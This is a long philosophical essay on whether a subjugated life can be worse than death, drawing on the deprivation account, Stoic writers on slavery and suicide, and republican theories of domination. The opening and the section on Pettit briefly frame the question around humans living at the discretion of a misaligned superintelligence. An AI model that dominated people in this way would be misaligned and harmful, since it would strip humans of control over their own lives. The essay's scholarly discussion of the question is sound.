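# Whether life under subjugation can be worse than death for the person who lives it

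## What it means for a life to be worse than death

For about two thousand years, writers have held that death is better than slavery. In the first century, the Roman Stoic Seneca wrote in *Moral Letters to Lucilius* that "the foulest death is preferable to the cleanest slavery." Republicans, enslaved people and Immanuel Kant later said similar things, often for different reasons. Slavery is the clearest case of subjugation, which means living under the power of another who can direct one's life and whom one cannot check or leave. The idea is also relevant to a possible future in which humans survive at the discretion of a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than humans and does not have the goals they would want it to have.

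A life under subjugation is worse than death if death would be better for the person than living that life. Even if some lives are worse than death in this sense, that does not show that anyone now living should die.

### Three readings of "better to die"

Someone who says they would rather die than live as a slave may mean that the rest of their life in slavery would hold more bad than good for them, so they would be better off without it. They may instead mean that submission is shameful or wrong, however their life turns out afterwards. Or they may mean that freedom is worth fighting for even at a serious risk of being killed.

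In this report, well-being means what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Giving money to charity may be morally good and may help others, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. Likewise, dying rather than submitting might be honourable and still deprive the person of a future that would have been good for them.

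The readings are easy to confuse in Seneca's own letter. A tyrant kept a man of Rhodes in a cage and fed him like an animal. When someone advised the man to end his life, he replied that a person may hope for anything while alive. Seneca allowed that this might be true but called the reply unmanly, because no reward, however great or certain, was worth "a shameful confession of weakness". If the rewards really were great and certain, the prisoner's future would probably have been good for him on balance. So Seneca's complaint is that survival on those terms was a disgrace, not that the man had misjudged his prospects. Yet he also writes in the letter that "mere living is not a good, but living well", which a reader could fairly take as a point about well-being.

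A person can be willing to risk death for freedom and still think a subjugated life is better than death. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100 to someone, a subjugated future 20, and death 0. A revolt that wins freedom with probability *p*, and otherwise kills the rebel, has an expected worth of 100*p*, which is more than submission is worth whenever *p* is above 0.2. The rebel could therefore accept almost an 80% chance of dying while thinking a subjugated life worth having. Someone who says "liberty or death" before a battle may mean only that they accept a risk of this kind.

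The Cold War debate over whether it was better to be "red" or dead had the same ambiguity. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher McMahan pointed out that the slogan might express a judgement about whether one would find one's own life under Soviet domination worth living, or about which outcome was better for a whole country. He also observed that no actual policy offered a plain choice between the two outcomes. Policies changed the probability of each, so ranking them was only one premise in a longer argument.

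Only the claim about well-being bears directly on whether subjugation can be worse than death for the person who lives it. The claims about honour and risk can both be true even if the claim about well-being is false, so it matters which claim each author meant.

### The deprivation account

To compare a future with death, we need a view of what death does to the person who dies. According to the most widely discussed view, the deprivation account, death is bad for a person to the extent that it takes away a future that would have been good. Nagel (1970) gave an influential modern statement of this account in *Death*. He argued that being dead has no unpleasant features of its own, so death can be an evil only because of what we lose by it.

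On this account, death can also be good for the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for a final five, so her death is bad for her overall. If the 25 years would instead have gone badly and only the last five fairly well, the same death would be good for her overall.

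The test behind both verdicts compares a person's whole life if they live on with their whole life if they die now. *P* is the balance of good and bad in their life so far, *G* is the goods their future would contain, and *E* is its evils. Their lifetime total is *P* + *G* − *E* if they live on and *P* if they die now, so the difference is *G* − *E*. Living on is better for the person than death if this figure is positive, and worse if it is negative. Leak (2026) puts the test in this form in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*. He sets death at zero and compares it with a future worth 100, which death would take away, and a future worth −100, which death would prevent.

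A person's past is the same whether they die now or live on, so someone enslaved at fifty after a happy life might have a good life as a whole and still face a future worse than death. The comparison with death covers everything still to come, including any years after the subjugation ends. One remaining pleasure is not enough to make a future worth having. Leak imagines someone who eats a nice meal once a week and walks on hot coals the rest of the time. Death would deprive this person of the meals, but it would hardly be a deprivation overall.

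A living person whose goods and evils offset each other has a welfare level of zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on death, the dead arguably have no welfare level at all, just as a bag of concrete has none. Scoring death at zero therefore means that death adds nothing further to the person's total welfare, not that the dead have a welfare level of zero.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus would have rejected the comparison. He argued that everything good or bad lies in sensation, and that death is the end of sensation, so death is nothing to us. If he is right, death cannot be bad for a person by removing a good future, or good for them by sparing them a terrible one. The usual reply is that things can be good or bad for us because of what they prevent. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, even if it brings no pleasure.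 This reply seems to me decisive enough to proceed on, and even someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can accept it.

Death may not be better as soon as the bad in a life outweighs the good. Nagel thought that experience itself is "emphatically positive", over and above the good and bad things in it, so that life can be worth living even when the bad outweighs the good. If so, death would be better than a subjugated life only if the bad outweighed the good by a considerable margin. In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee tries to turn this idea into a formula and argues that every version fails. If the bonus for being alive grows in proportion to the length of a life, then an endless life of featureless experience, with no pleasure, knowledge or friendship, is better than any finite life, however excellent. If every life gets the same fixed bonus instead, that bonus must exceed all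 the badness of a mildly bad 73-year life to make it worth living. But then a life consisting of one minute of suffering, about 38 million times as bad as a minute of the longer life, would be worth living too.

Lee concludes that life itself is neutral and that only its contents count. A defender of Nagel could still give life itself a small positive value and accept mild versions of these results, but such a small value would barely lower the point at which a life becomes worse than death. David Benatar, a philosopher who holds that it is better never to have been born, gives another reason for lowering that point. He thinks death is bad both because it annihilates the person and because it deprives them of goods. Anyone who agrees will call a future worse than death only if its evils exceed its goods by some margin.

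Benatar's view also depends on separating a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. He notes that most people do not think lacking a limb makes a life worth ending, yet many of them think it better not to create a person who will lack one. Bayne (2010), in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, doubts that there are two thresholds. He thinks the same condition makes a life worth starting or continuing, roughly that its goods defeat its harms, and that people may be confusing a life not worth starting with a life less good than another child's would have been. Calling a life worse than death is a judgement about whether it is worth continuing. On either view, parents can refuse to bring a child into bondage without implying that a child already in bondage would be better off dead.

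### What counts as good or bad for a person

The test leaves open what belongs in the sum. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, which Jeremy Bentham measured by intensity and duration. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels.

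Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they notice getting it. But upbringing shapes what people want. A man who has trained as a monk since childhood, for example, may choose to stay in the monastery because he cannot picture anything else. Some desire theorists therefore judge a life by what the person would want if fully informed.

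According to objective list theories, some things other than pleasure and satisfied desire are good for people. Knowledge and friendship are commonly listed, and some philosophers add autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Critics find it elitist to tell people that they benefit from things they neither enjoy nor want.

An objective list can also include virtue. Socrates, Plato and Aristotle all treated virtue as in some sense part of a person's own good. For anyone who agrees with them, disgrace is bad for the disgraced person, so an argument from honour can become an argument about well-being.

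Including freedom on the list does not show that losing it could make a life worse than death. Nagel describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him in the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his needs and he does not mind his condition, but Nagel still considers the injury a grave misfortune for him. The case supports the view that a person can suffer a great loss without feeling it. However, a person's future can still be worth something after a great loss. If freedom is only a good, losing it only takes away a benefit, and any remaining pleasure or friendship still counts in favour of living. For a life without suffering to be worse than death, being unfree would have to be bad in itself, and bad enough to outweigh the goods that remain.

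### Interference, domination and suffering

Consider a servant whose master may lawfully beat her, lock her up or sell her, and whom no court would protect. In forty years he does none of these things. She eats well, likes her work, arranges her days much as she pleases and does not live in fear of him.

Interference means blocking, forcing or altering someone's choices, and the servant experiences very little of it. Domination means being exposed to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used, and she is completely dominated. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) accordingly describes freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". Suffering is distinct from both interference and domination. The servant suffers no more than a contented free person, so she is subjugated without suffering.

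The three can also vary independently in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a community whose rules govern life down to the tiniest detail but give nobody arbitrary power, so its members face heavy interference but little domination. It also describes a slave who avoids trouble by learning to read his master's moods. His life improves in one respect, but his master's power over him is unchanged. A legal reform that curbed the master's power would make the slave freer without necessarily making his life better overall.

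Outside such examples, unchecked power usually brings interference, and often fear and pain. Testimony about actual slavery is therefore hard to use as evidence about domination alone, because a person who says that bondage was worse than death may mean the whipping, the separation from family or the power that allowed both. The contented servant is subject to the power without these other harms. A hedonist would find nothing bad in her condition to weigh against her comforts, and a desire theorist would have to ask whether she wants to be free. An objective list theorist who counts domination as an evil would have to say how much it weighs against those comforts.

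## Seneca, Epictetus and Cato on death and slavery

### Cato and Caesar's pardon

Seneca was a Stoic. Stoicism, a school of philosophy that began in Athens around 300 BC, taught that virtue is the only good. Its Roman hero was Marcus Porcius Cato, a senator who had long opposed Julius Caesar. In 46 BC, Cato was in charge of the North African port of Utica when Caesar beat his opponents' army nearby. Cato, who was forty-eight, killed himself before Caesar reached the city.

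Cato could probably have lived. According to Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Younger*, written about 150 years later, the Roman merchants of Utica wanted to beg Caesar for mercy, first of all for Cato. Cato told them to ask for themselves but not for him, because prayer was for the conquered and pleas for grace were for people who had done wrong. Lucius Caesar, a relative of Julius Caesar, offered to kneel before him on Cato's behalf. Cato answered that he did not want to be "under obligations to the tyrant for his illegal acts". He said Caesar broke the law even in saving people "as if their master", since he had no right to be their lord.

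By accepting a pardon, Cato would have conceded that Caesar had the right to punish him and that he had done something to deserve it. He would also have owed the rest of his life to Caesar's goodwill. He had less reason to fear cruelty. Plutarch thought that Caesar would probably have been lenient, and Cato's son, who stayed in Utica, came to no harm. But in *Life of Caesar* Plutarch is more doubtful, because Caesar wrote an angry treatise against Cato after his death. If Caesar had spared him, Cato would have lived under the unchecked power of someone who mostly left him alone. Except for Cato's hatred of it, such a life would have been close to subjugation without suffering.

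Cato found the prospect of living under Caesar intolerable for reasons to do with his own rank and record, and he did not think everyone else would be better off dead. He helped Lucius Caesar plan how to win mercy for the merchants, and he worked through a night and most of the next day to get his allies away by sea. He told his son to stay out of politics, which implies that he expected his son to live under the new regime. When Statyllius, a young admirer, insisted on sharing his fate, Cato asked two philosophers to cure the young man's "swollen pride" and bring him back to his own best interests.

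Over supper on his last evening, Cato argued fiercely for the Stoic paradox that only the good man is free and all bad men are slaves. That same night, Plutarch reports, he hit one of his slaves in the mouth when they were slow to obey him. When his son and friends tried to prevent his death, he asked when anyone had judged him mad, and said that he must be master of whatever course he chose. They gave way, and he said, "Now I am my own master." The freedom he cared about was that of a Roman citizen with no lord above him, and he evidently saw no conflict between that freedom and owning other people.

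Augustine later saw weakness in Cato's suicide, and Kant, who condemned suicide, found Cato's the hardest case to condemn. His death raises a different problem for Stoics. If only the good man is free, and Cato was good, he would have stayed free under Caesar whether or not Caesar pardoned him.

### Seneca's letters

A century after Cato, Seneca argued that death is always available as a way out of servitude. In his reply to the caged man of Rhodes, who thought that a living person may hope for anything, Seneca does more than charge him with unmanliness. He asks whether he should reflect that "Fortune has all power over one who lives", or that she has none over someone who knows how to die. A prisoner who will accept anything to stay alive has put himself in the power of whoever sets the terms. Seneca concludes that nobody should accept life on just any terms.

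Seneca adds that we cannot complain of life, because "it keeps no one against his will." He infers that nobody is unhappy except by his own fault. This harsh inference holds only if everyone can leave life, and can do so without losing anything they could reasonably want to keep.

Seneca's evidence comes mostly from the Roman arena. He describes three men who killed themselves. One was a German captive who was due to face wild animals that morning, and Seneca follows his story with the remark that the foulest death is preferable to the cleanest slavery. Another was on his way to the games in a cart. The third, whom the organisers had armed for a staged sea battle, asked why he had not long ago escaped "all this torture and all this mockery". All three were living in terror and could expect a violent death, perhaps within hours, so on the deprivation account they had little good future to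 lose. Their deaths may show that some slavery is worse than death, but they were enduring about the foulest slavery in Rome, so their deaths are not evidence about the cleanest. Seneca also does not mention the captives in the same training schools who chose to go on living.

The fame of such stories is also a poor guide to what most Romans thought. Griffin (1986) observes in *Philosophy, Cato, and Roman Suicide* that we tend to think of suicide as the typical Roman death because the greatest writers of the period celebrated it. She sees no reason to suppose there was an epidemic of suicide.

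Seneca is less absolute than his best-known sentence. He writes that no general rule can settle whether to wait for death when a power beyond our control threatens us with it. He approves of Socrates' decision to spend thirty days in prison awaiting execution so that he could respect the laws and be of use to his friends.

The Spartan boy in Letter 77 is closer to a test of slavery by itself. Enemies captured him when he was young, and he kept crying out, "I will not be a slave!" He killed himself the first time they ordered him to do a degrading task, fetching a chamber pot. The story includes no whipping or hunger, so he seems to have objected to taking the order. Seneca then asks his reader whether he would not rather have his own son die like this "than reach old age by weakly yielding". This is a very strong claim, since he is comparing death with a long life in slavery.

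But the word "weakly" makes it a complaint about conduct again. Seneca does not ask what the boy's later life would have been like, or whether he might have gone home. The boy had only just become a slave and could not have known much about what he was refusing.

Seneca tells the story to shame a free man out of his fear of death. He says this man is a slave to other people, to his business and to life itself, for "life, if courage to die be lacking, is slavery." Slavery here means fearing death rather than being someone's property, so the word applies to a rich Roman who clings to his dinners but not to a captive who is ready to die. Ranking death above slavery in this sense tells us little about people who live under a master.

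### What the Stoics counted as good

The letters draw on the Stoic theory that only virtue is good, which Stephens (2014) explains in *Epictetus on Fearing Death*. Life and death, health and illness, wealth and poverty, and pleasure and pain are all "indifferents", meaning that none of them makes a person's life go better or worse. Some indifferents are still "preferred", because it is natural and reasonable to choose health over illness, or life over death, as long as the choice does not conflict with virtue. By the same reasoning, legal freedom must be preferred and slavery dispreferred. A wise person would choose freedom if offered both, but would not think himself worse off if he had to be a slave.

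In *On Ends*, a dialogue Cicero wrote the year after Cato's death at Utica, Cato explains when it is right to leave life. A person should stay alive if his circumstances are mostly in accordance with nature, as when he is healthy. If they are mostly contrary to nature, or he foresees that they will be, it is appropriate for him to die. Virtue and happiness do not affect the decision, so a wise man may have reason to die while he is perfectly happy, and a fool may have reason to live although he is miserable. The fool is equally miserable whether he stays or goes, and the Stoics held that living longer does not add to his misery, so the decision depends only on natural advantages.

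This looks much like the test from the deprivation account, since both weigh the favourable things ahead of someone against the unfavourable ones. The Stoics, however, deny that any of these things is good or bad for the person. Their weighing can show what it is appropriate to do, but not that the person would be better off dead, because on their theory he would be neither better nor worse off.

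Cicero's test does not support Seneca's ranking when applied to slavery. A slave who is healthy, well fed and among friends may have more things in accordance with nature than against it, in which case he ought to stay alive. To prefer death to even the cleanest slavery, as Seneca does, a Stoic would have to hold that being unfree outweighs all natural advantages combined, which Cicero's Cato never claims.

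Nor does slavery appear among the accepted grounds for leaving life that Mas (2025) gathers in *De rationali e vita excessu*, a study of the Stoics and their later critic Plotinus. Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers, reports that the wise man may die for his country or his friends, or because of severe pain, mutilation or incurable disease. Elias, a commentator from late antiquity, reports that the Stoics compared life to a banquet, which a guest might leave for any of five reasons:

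- a god sends a sudden necessity, as with Socrates
- a tyrant forces the guest to do wicked things
- he has a grave illness that nobody can cure
- he is destitute
- he is losing his mind

The tyrant most closely resembles a slave's master, but the objection to him is that he forces people to do wicked things. That objection would not apply to a master who gave only decent orders.

### If slavery cannot harm the wise

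In *On Benefits*, Seneca writes that it is a mistake to think slavery "pervades a man's whole being", because "the better part of him is exempt from it". In his view, when a man is enslaved through misfortune, his master can buy and sell only his body, and his mind remains free. Cicero's Cato likewise says that only the wise man is free, and that his soul cannot be chained even if his body is.

These claims are hard to reconcile with the view that death is better than slavery. If only the loss of virtue can harm someone, and no master can take virtue away, then slavery does not harm the wise. Death does not harm them either, so neither is worse for them than the other. Slavery does not harm the foolish either, because their own vice already makes them miserable and a master cannot add to that misery. On this theory, then, slavery cannot be worse than death for anyone's well-being.

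Epictetus, who taught in the generation after Seneca, had been a slave. Lit Hub's *What the Stoic Philosophers Knew About Being Free* traces the emotional force of freedom in the ancient world to the everyday reality of slavery, in which a master controlled a slave's movements all day. Epictetus treated both freedom and slavery as states of mind. He taught that a person is free if he wants nothing that another person can give him or take away. By this standard, a man who has twice been consul but fears the emperor's displeasure is as much a slave as someone who has been sold three times.

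Gaining legal freedom may change very little. Epictetus describes a slave who longs for his release, gets it, and then has to flatter rich men for his supper. He comes to miss the days when someone else clothed him, fed him and nursed him when he was ill. Diogenes the Cynic stayed free even when pirates captured and sold him. He scolded the pirates for feeding their captives badly and told his new owner how to bring up his children. Epictetus did not claim to have this kind of freedom himself. He said he prayed for it but still cared too much about his "poor body".

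If Diogenes can be free while someone owns him, he does not need to die to be free. In the same discourse, though, Epictetus seems to say the reverse about animals. He says that the more comfortably a tame lion lives, the more slavish its condition. Some birds die rather than live in a cage, and Epictetus calls free only those animals that cannot endure capture and escape it by death. Taken alone, these examples imply that comfort does not make up for captivity. But Epictetus thinks a human captive can judge confinement to be a matter of indifference, which a bird cannot do. The comparison therefore fails on his own terms, though it conveys well why people hate confinement.

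Mas argues that if virtue is enough for happiness and the wise man never loses it, he can never have a good reason to leave life. Since the Stoics said he sometimes does, Mas says, they in effect admitted that a happy life also needs some bodily and external goods. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Stephens discusses, makes the related charge that the Stoic, by deciding to die, becomes as deeply entangled in the world and its evils as an angry person is. Stephens replies that Nussbaum relies on Seneca's work on anger and leaves out what Epictetus wrote about leaving life.

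A Stoic can escape the dilemma by denying that reasons to live or die must concern happiness. Virtue consists partly in choosing sensibly among indifferents, things that are neither good nor bad in themselves, and sometimes the sensible choice may be to die. This makes the theory consistent, but the Stoic can then no longer claim that death is better for the person. Someone who feels that slavery would ruin his life must instead count freedom, or something that depends on it, as a genuine good.

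### Death as a protection for character

One reply is that subjugation threatens virtue, the one thing the Stoics counted as good, because a tyrant may demand that someone take part in a crime. When the Thirty Tyrants ordered Socrates to arrest an innocent man, Leon of Salamis, he refused, although he knew he might die for it. Epictetus comments that a base act cannot save such a man, who "is saved by dying, not by running away."

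Socrates, however, protected his character by refusing, and he left it to the tyrants to decide whether to kill him. Seneca thinks slaves can refuse too. He writes that they need not obey in everything, and that they will not carry out treasonable orders or help with a crime. A perfectly wise slave could always refuse and take the punishment, so his virtue would never require him to end his own life. The argument works better for ordinary people, who may give in under torture or become cruel after years of serving a cruel master. They might reasonably dread what they would become. If virtue is part of well-being, as many ancient philosophers thought, a future of forced wrongdoing could be very bad for them, possibly worse than death. Because the wrongdoing is what makes that future so bad, a slave whose master asks him to keep the accounts honestly does not have this reason to prefer death.

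Stephens finds a broader version of this reply in Epictetus, who held that a decision about life or death depends on a person's role and character as well as on universal duties. Epictetus approved of an Olympic athlete who refused a life-saving amputation of his genitals, and he would not give up the beard that marked him as a philosopher. This would explain why Cato could not accept a pardon that he helped others to obtain. It also makes the verdict personal. If survival as Caesar's dependant was incompatible with being Cato, that does not show that death would be better than subjugation for a merchant in Utica, or for anyone whose sense of who they are does not depend on having no superior.

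Epictetus did not accept weak reasons for choosing death. When a friend resolved to die "for no reason at all", Epictetus worked hard to talk him out of it, calling such a death the murder of an innocent person and the loss of a friend and fellow citizen. He urged students who were tired of life to remain where god had stationed them. He also sided with his teacher Musonius Rufus against the senator Thrasea, who had said that he would rather be killed today than banished tomorrow. Epictetus thought it wrong to prefer death to banishment, even though banishment put a man where the emperor chose to send him.

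Death is a poor way to preserve agency because the dead make no choices. Dying can stop someone else from directing a person's life, and Cato may have wanted no more than that. But it also ends any power the person has to direct his own life, and a slave with a few hours of his own each day still has some.

### The open door

The other reply is that a slave who knows he can leave life is already free. *The Discourses of Epictetus* compares life to a smoky room. Epictetus will stay if the smoke is moderate and leave if there is too much, remembering that the door is open. Children who tire of a game say they will not play any longer, and adults may do the same, "but if you stay, do not complain." If ordered to live on Gyarus, a wretched island to which Rome sent criminals, he will go, and if the smoke there is too thick, he will leave for a place where nobody can hinder him.

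The open door is supposed to free people from threats. A tyrant controls us by threatening something we care about, and he can tell what to threaten from what we guard most closely. Death is the last thing he can threaten, so someone who does not fear it can decide for himself whether to obey. Epictetus quotes the Cynic philosopher Demetrius, who told the emperor Nero, "You threaten me with death, but nature threatens you."

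Readiness to die may also weaken the master's position. Diogenes is supposed to have written to the king of Persia that he could no more enslave the Athenians than he could enslave fish, because fish die when someone catches them. If the Athenians did the same, the king's preparations for war would be useless. This argument could deter only a conqueror who wants living subjects. One who wanted the land, or who did not care whether the inhabitants survived, would lose nothing by their deaths.

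As an account of freedom, the open door gives a slave a reason to stay alive. If knowing that he could leave makes him free, he is free already and would lose that freedom by dying. Considering his well-being leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a captive's remaining life is equally likely to be worth 50 or −80 to him, and he will find out which before most of it has passed. If he can never leave, his prospects average −15, which is worse than death at zero. If he can leave, by escape or by death, once he learns that his future is the bad one, his worst outcome is close to zero and his prospects average about 25, so he does better to wait. This assumes that he will judge correctly when the time comes, and the friend whom Epictetus had to dissuade shows how easily people can get this wrong.

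The option of suicide does not reduce the master's power over the slave while the slave lives, and it may not be available at all. Seneca insists that nothing stops a man who wants to die, but his own stories mention guards who watched captives closely, and he had heard only about the captives who got past them. A better-guarded captive would lack the freedom that Seneca promised everyone, and his prospects would go back to −15.

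Love for another person can prevent someone from choosing death as effectively as guards can. In Letter 78 Seneca recalls an illness in his youth that left him so wasted that he often wanted to end his life. He held back for the sake of his kind old father, considering "how little power he had to bear bravely the loss of me." So he commanded himself to live, and he remarks that sometimes even living is an act of bravery. His studies and his friends then helped him to recover. A slave with an ageing parent, or with a child who has nobody else, would have the same reason to stay alive, however bad life became.

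## The republican view that living at another's will is slavery

Writers in the republican tradition could readily account for the harm slavery does to the slave, because they treated freedom as a great good and defined it as having no master. The Stoics found this harm hard to explain, because they thought that only virtue was good. The republican tradition began in ancient Rome and later shaped Italian, Dutch and English political thought and the American and French revolutions. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) explains that the Romans used *dominatio* for a master's relationship with a slave, and that they considered the slave wholly unfree however much latitude the master gave.

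### Cicero's speeches against Antony

Cicero stated an extreme form of this view in the *Philippics*, speeches he wrote in 44 and 43 BC, after Caesar's assassination, to turn the Senate against Mark Antony. He wrote that peace is sweet, but that slavery is "the worst of all evils" and people should repel it by war and even by death (*Philippics* 2.113).

In the eighth of his *Philippics*, Cicero attacks Calenus, a senator who favoured peace with Antony. He argues that no cause of war is more just than the wish to repel slavery (*Philippics, 8.12*). Even if a master is not tyrannical, Cicero says, it is "a most miserable thing" that the master could be if he chose.

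This makes the master's power an evil whether or not he uses it. The stories in Seneca and Plutarch separate power from its use less clearly. Seneca's captives were facing a violent death, the Spartan boy had to obey a degrading order, and Cato hated the idea of owing his life to Caesar. The slave in Cicero's sentence need not face anything of the kind. Cicero attaches the slave's misery to what the master is able to do and says nothing about the slave's state of mind, so the natural reading is that subjugation is bad for people even when it causes them no suffering. He could still mean that the slave is miserable because he worries about what his master may do, in which case the real evil would be fear.

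Cicero compares slavery with death in the tenth speech. He says that life is more than breathing and that a slave has "literally no life at all". If that were strictly true, slavery would be equal to death rather than worse. But he then says that if the Romans could become immortal by avoiding the present danger, slavery would be even more worth avoiding because it would last longer. If a year of slavery held even slightly more good than bad, extra years of it would be a benefit. Cicero thinks they would make things worse, which implies that each year of slavery is worse than nothing.

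Cicero's reason concerns honour. He says other nations can endure slavery because they will accept anything that spares them toil and pain, whereas Romans judge everything by "the standard of dignity and virtue". If slavery made a person's life worse than nothing, it should do so for people of other nations too. Cicero owned slaves himself and did not suggest that they would be better off dead.

Cicero himself had not lived by this ranking. He had accepted a pardon and lived under Caesar's rule until the assassination. In *Philippics* 3.29 he admits that he and his fellow senators had put up with things no free city should endure, some because they were too fond of life and others because they hoped to recover their freedom. On the deprivation account, that hope was a good reason to stay alive.

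### Locke and Rousseau

John Locke, writing in England in the 1680s, also condemned absolute power over another person, but he left it to the slave to judge whether his life was worth its hardship. In *The Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that nobody has the right to end his own life, so nobody can give another person that right by agreeing to be a slave. He accepts slavery only when someone has forfeited his life by an act that deserves death, in which case the person entitled to kill him may delay doing so and use him as a slave. Locke says this does the slave no injury, because whenever he "finds the hardship of his slavery outweigh the value of his life", he can resist his master and bring on the death he wants.

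It is unclear whether Locke thinks the slave is entitled to do this or is only observing that he can. *Locke's "Of Slavery," Despotical Power and Tyranny* points out that scholars also disagree about whether he was defending slavery at all. He had helped make policy for colonies that relied on slavery. The passage also assumes that a master will kill a slave who resists, though the master might whip or chain him instead.

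Locke's comparison between hardship and the value of life nevertheless resembles the test that weighs a future's goods against its evils, and it gives a different answer from Cicero's. The master has absolute power over the slave from the first day. If that power were enough to make life worse than death, the slave would have reason to want death immediately. In Locke's version, he has reason to want it only once the hardship outweighs the value of his life. A slave with a mild master might never reach that point.

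Locke objected to absolute power mainly because it is dangerous. He argued that anyone who wants power over others without their consent would probably use them as he pleased once he had it, and kill them if he felt like it. Freedom therefore protects a person's life and safety. This is a strong reason to resist subjugation, but it has less force for someone who already lives safely under a master.

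Jean-Jacques Rousseau came closer to Cicero. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he answered the Dutch jurist Grotius, who had argued that if one person can sell himself into slavery, a whole people can likewise submit to a king. Rousseau replied that to give up liberty is "to renounce being a man", along with the rights and even the duties of humanity, and that nothing can compensate someone who gives up everything.

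Rousseau is talking about a contract here, though he may sound as if he is claiming that nothing in a slave's life could make up for his lost freedom. A master owns whatever his slave has, so anything the master paid for the slave's freedom would still belong to the master, and the slave would have sold himself for nothing. A loss can also be beyond compensation without making life worse than death. Parents who lose a child may feel that nothing could make up for it and still have lives worth living.

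Rousseau's remark also concerns people who give their liberty away, and most slaves never did. Rousseau argues in *Of the Social Contract* that force creates no right. A robber with a pistol can make me hand over my purse, but I have no duty to give it to him if I can keep it. Someone enslaved by force is in the same position. He has renounced nothing, so on Rousseau's own argument he keeps his rights and his humanity.

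Rousseau comments on subjugation without suffering. Defenders of absolute monarchy said that it gave subjects peace. Rousseau answered that dungeons are peaceful too, and that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived peacefully while they waited for him to eat them. The example is a warning against trusting a quiet master, but the cave is so terrible because the Cyclops is going to eat the Greeks. The example therefore doesn't show how bad the cave would be if he never ate them.

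### "Liberty or death"

Many English speakers in the eighteenth century knew Cato's story from Joseph Addison's tragedy *Cato* (1713). Addison's hero tells his allies that "a day, an hour, of virtuous liberty is worth a whole eternity in bondage." If bondage had even a small constant positive value, an eternity of it would eventually be worth more than an hour of liberty. Taken literally, then, the line implies, as Cicero held, that time in bondage has no positive value. But Addison was writing verse for the stage, and audiences could applaud the line without believing it literally.

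The play was popular in the American colonies, and its language resembles the most famous statement of the idea, "give me liberty or give me death!" Patrick Henry is supposed to have ended a speech with those words in March 1775, when he urged a Virginia convention to prepare the colony's militia for war with Britain. His exact words are uncertain because the familiar text comes from William Wirt's 1817 biography, which relied on what witnesses remembered decades later.

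The "slavery" that colonists like Henry feared was rule by a Parliament in which they had no representatives. The English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley argued that even a small tax could count as slavery, because a Parliament that could make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last, which would reduce them to "as complete servitude" as any people in history had known. Cicero had made the same argument about the mild master. Jeremy Bentham and other opponents of American independence thought of freedom as the absence of interference, and by that measure a penny tax took away very little freedom.

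Critics quickly pointed out that some of the people complaining of slavery owned slaves themselves. Samuel Johnson asked in 1775 why "the loudest yelps for liberty" came from people who drove slaves. Henry had admitted in a 1773 letter that he owned slaves he had bought himself, that he found it inconvenient to live without them, and that he could not justify it. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, later compared his decision to run away with Henry's choice of liberty or death.

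Henry's hypocrisy makes his ranking of liberty above life hard to take as a considered judgement about well-being, though it does not prove the ranking wrong. If being subject to Parliament's unchecked power was worse than death for a prosperous lawyer, then the lives of the people he owned must have been far worse than death, and he showed no sign of believing that. He had also lived under Parliament all his life without finding it unbearable. He more likely meant the slogan as a call to arms.

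### Pettit's definition of domination

Philip Pettit has given the republican idea its most precise modern form. His 1997 definition, which Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies to superintelligent machines, sets three conditions for one person to dominate another:

- the dominator is able to interfere with the other person
- the dominator can do so arbitrarily, without having to take account of that person's interests or opinions
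- the interference would affect choices that the person is in a position to make

Pettit's wording a year earlier, quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), was "with impunity and at will" rather than "on an arbitrary basis". Both versions are about what the dominator can do. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with her employer's permission.

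Domination of this kind is always a matter of degree, and some of it is trivial. Pettit thinks it becomes clearly objectionable when it affects a person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's affairs. In his view, the law should protect everyone's basic liberties equally and well enough that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This "eyeball test" does not require perfect protection. Public opinion, for example, may be enough to stop a rich neighbour from abusing his position.

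The eyeball test depends on whether someone has good reason to be afraid, not on whether they feel fear. A timid citizen who cowers before people with no power over her is still free, while a slave brave enough to stare down his master is not. A person can even be dominated without knowing it until years later. The contented servant, whose master never uses his power over her, would fail the test even if she had never felt afraid.

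### From "dominated" to "better dead"

The servant's lack of freedom does not settle whether death would be better for her. Republicans have argued at length that people like her are unfree, but they have said much less about how a loss of freedom compares with everything else in a life.

The main republican argument was not designed to compare slavery with death. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) describes how Pettit uses the case of a "lucky slave" with a kindly owner. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be free. Since that is absurd, Pettit concludes that freedom must be something more. If the argument works, it shows that the lucky slave is still a slave. But it also relies on our seeing that he is lucky, and it would be strange to call him lucky if his life were worse than death.

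Quentin Skinner, the historian who did most to revive interest in the tradition, adds that people change their behaviour when they know that someone can interfere with them at will. They learn to flatter and to keep quiet. This harms them and can spoil a life that looks comfortable from outside. Neither Skinner nor Pettit concludes that such people would be better off dead.

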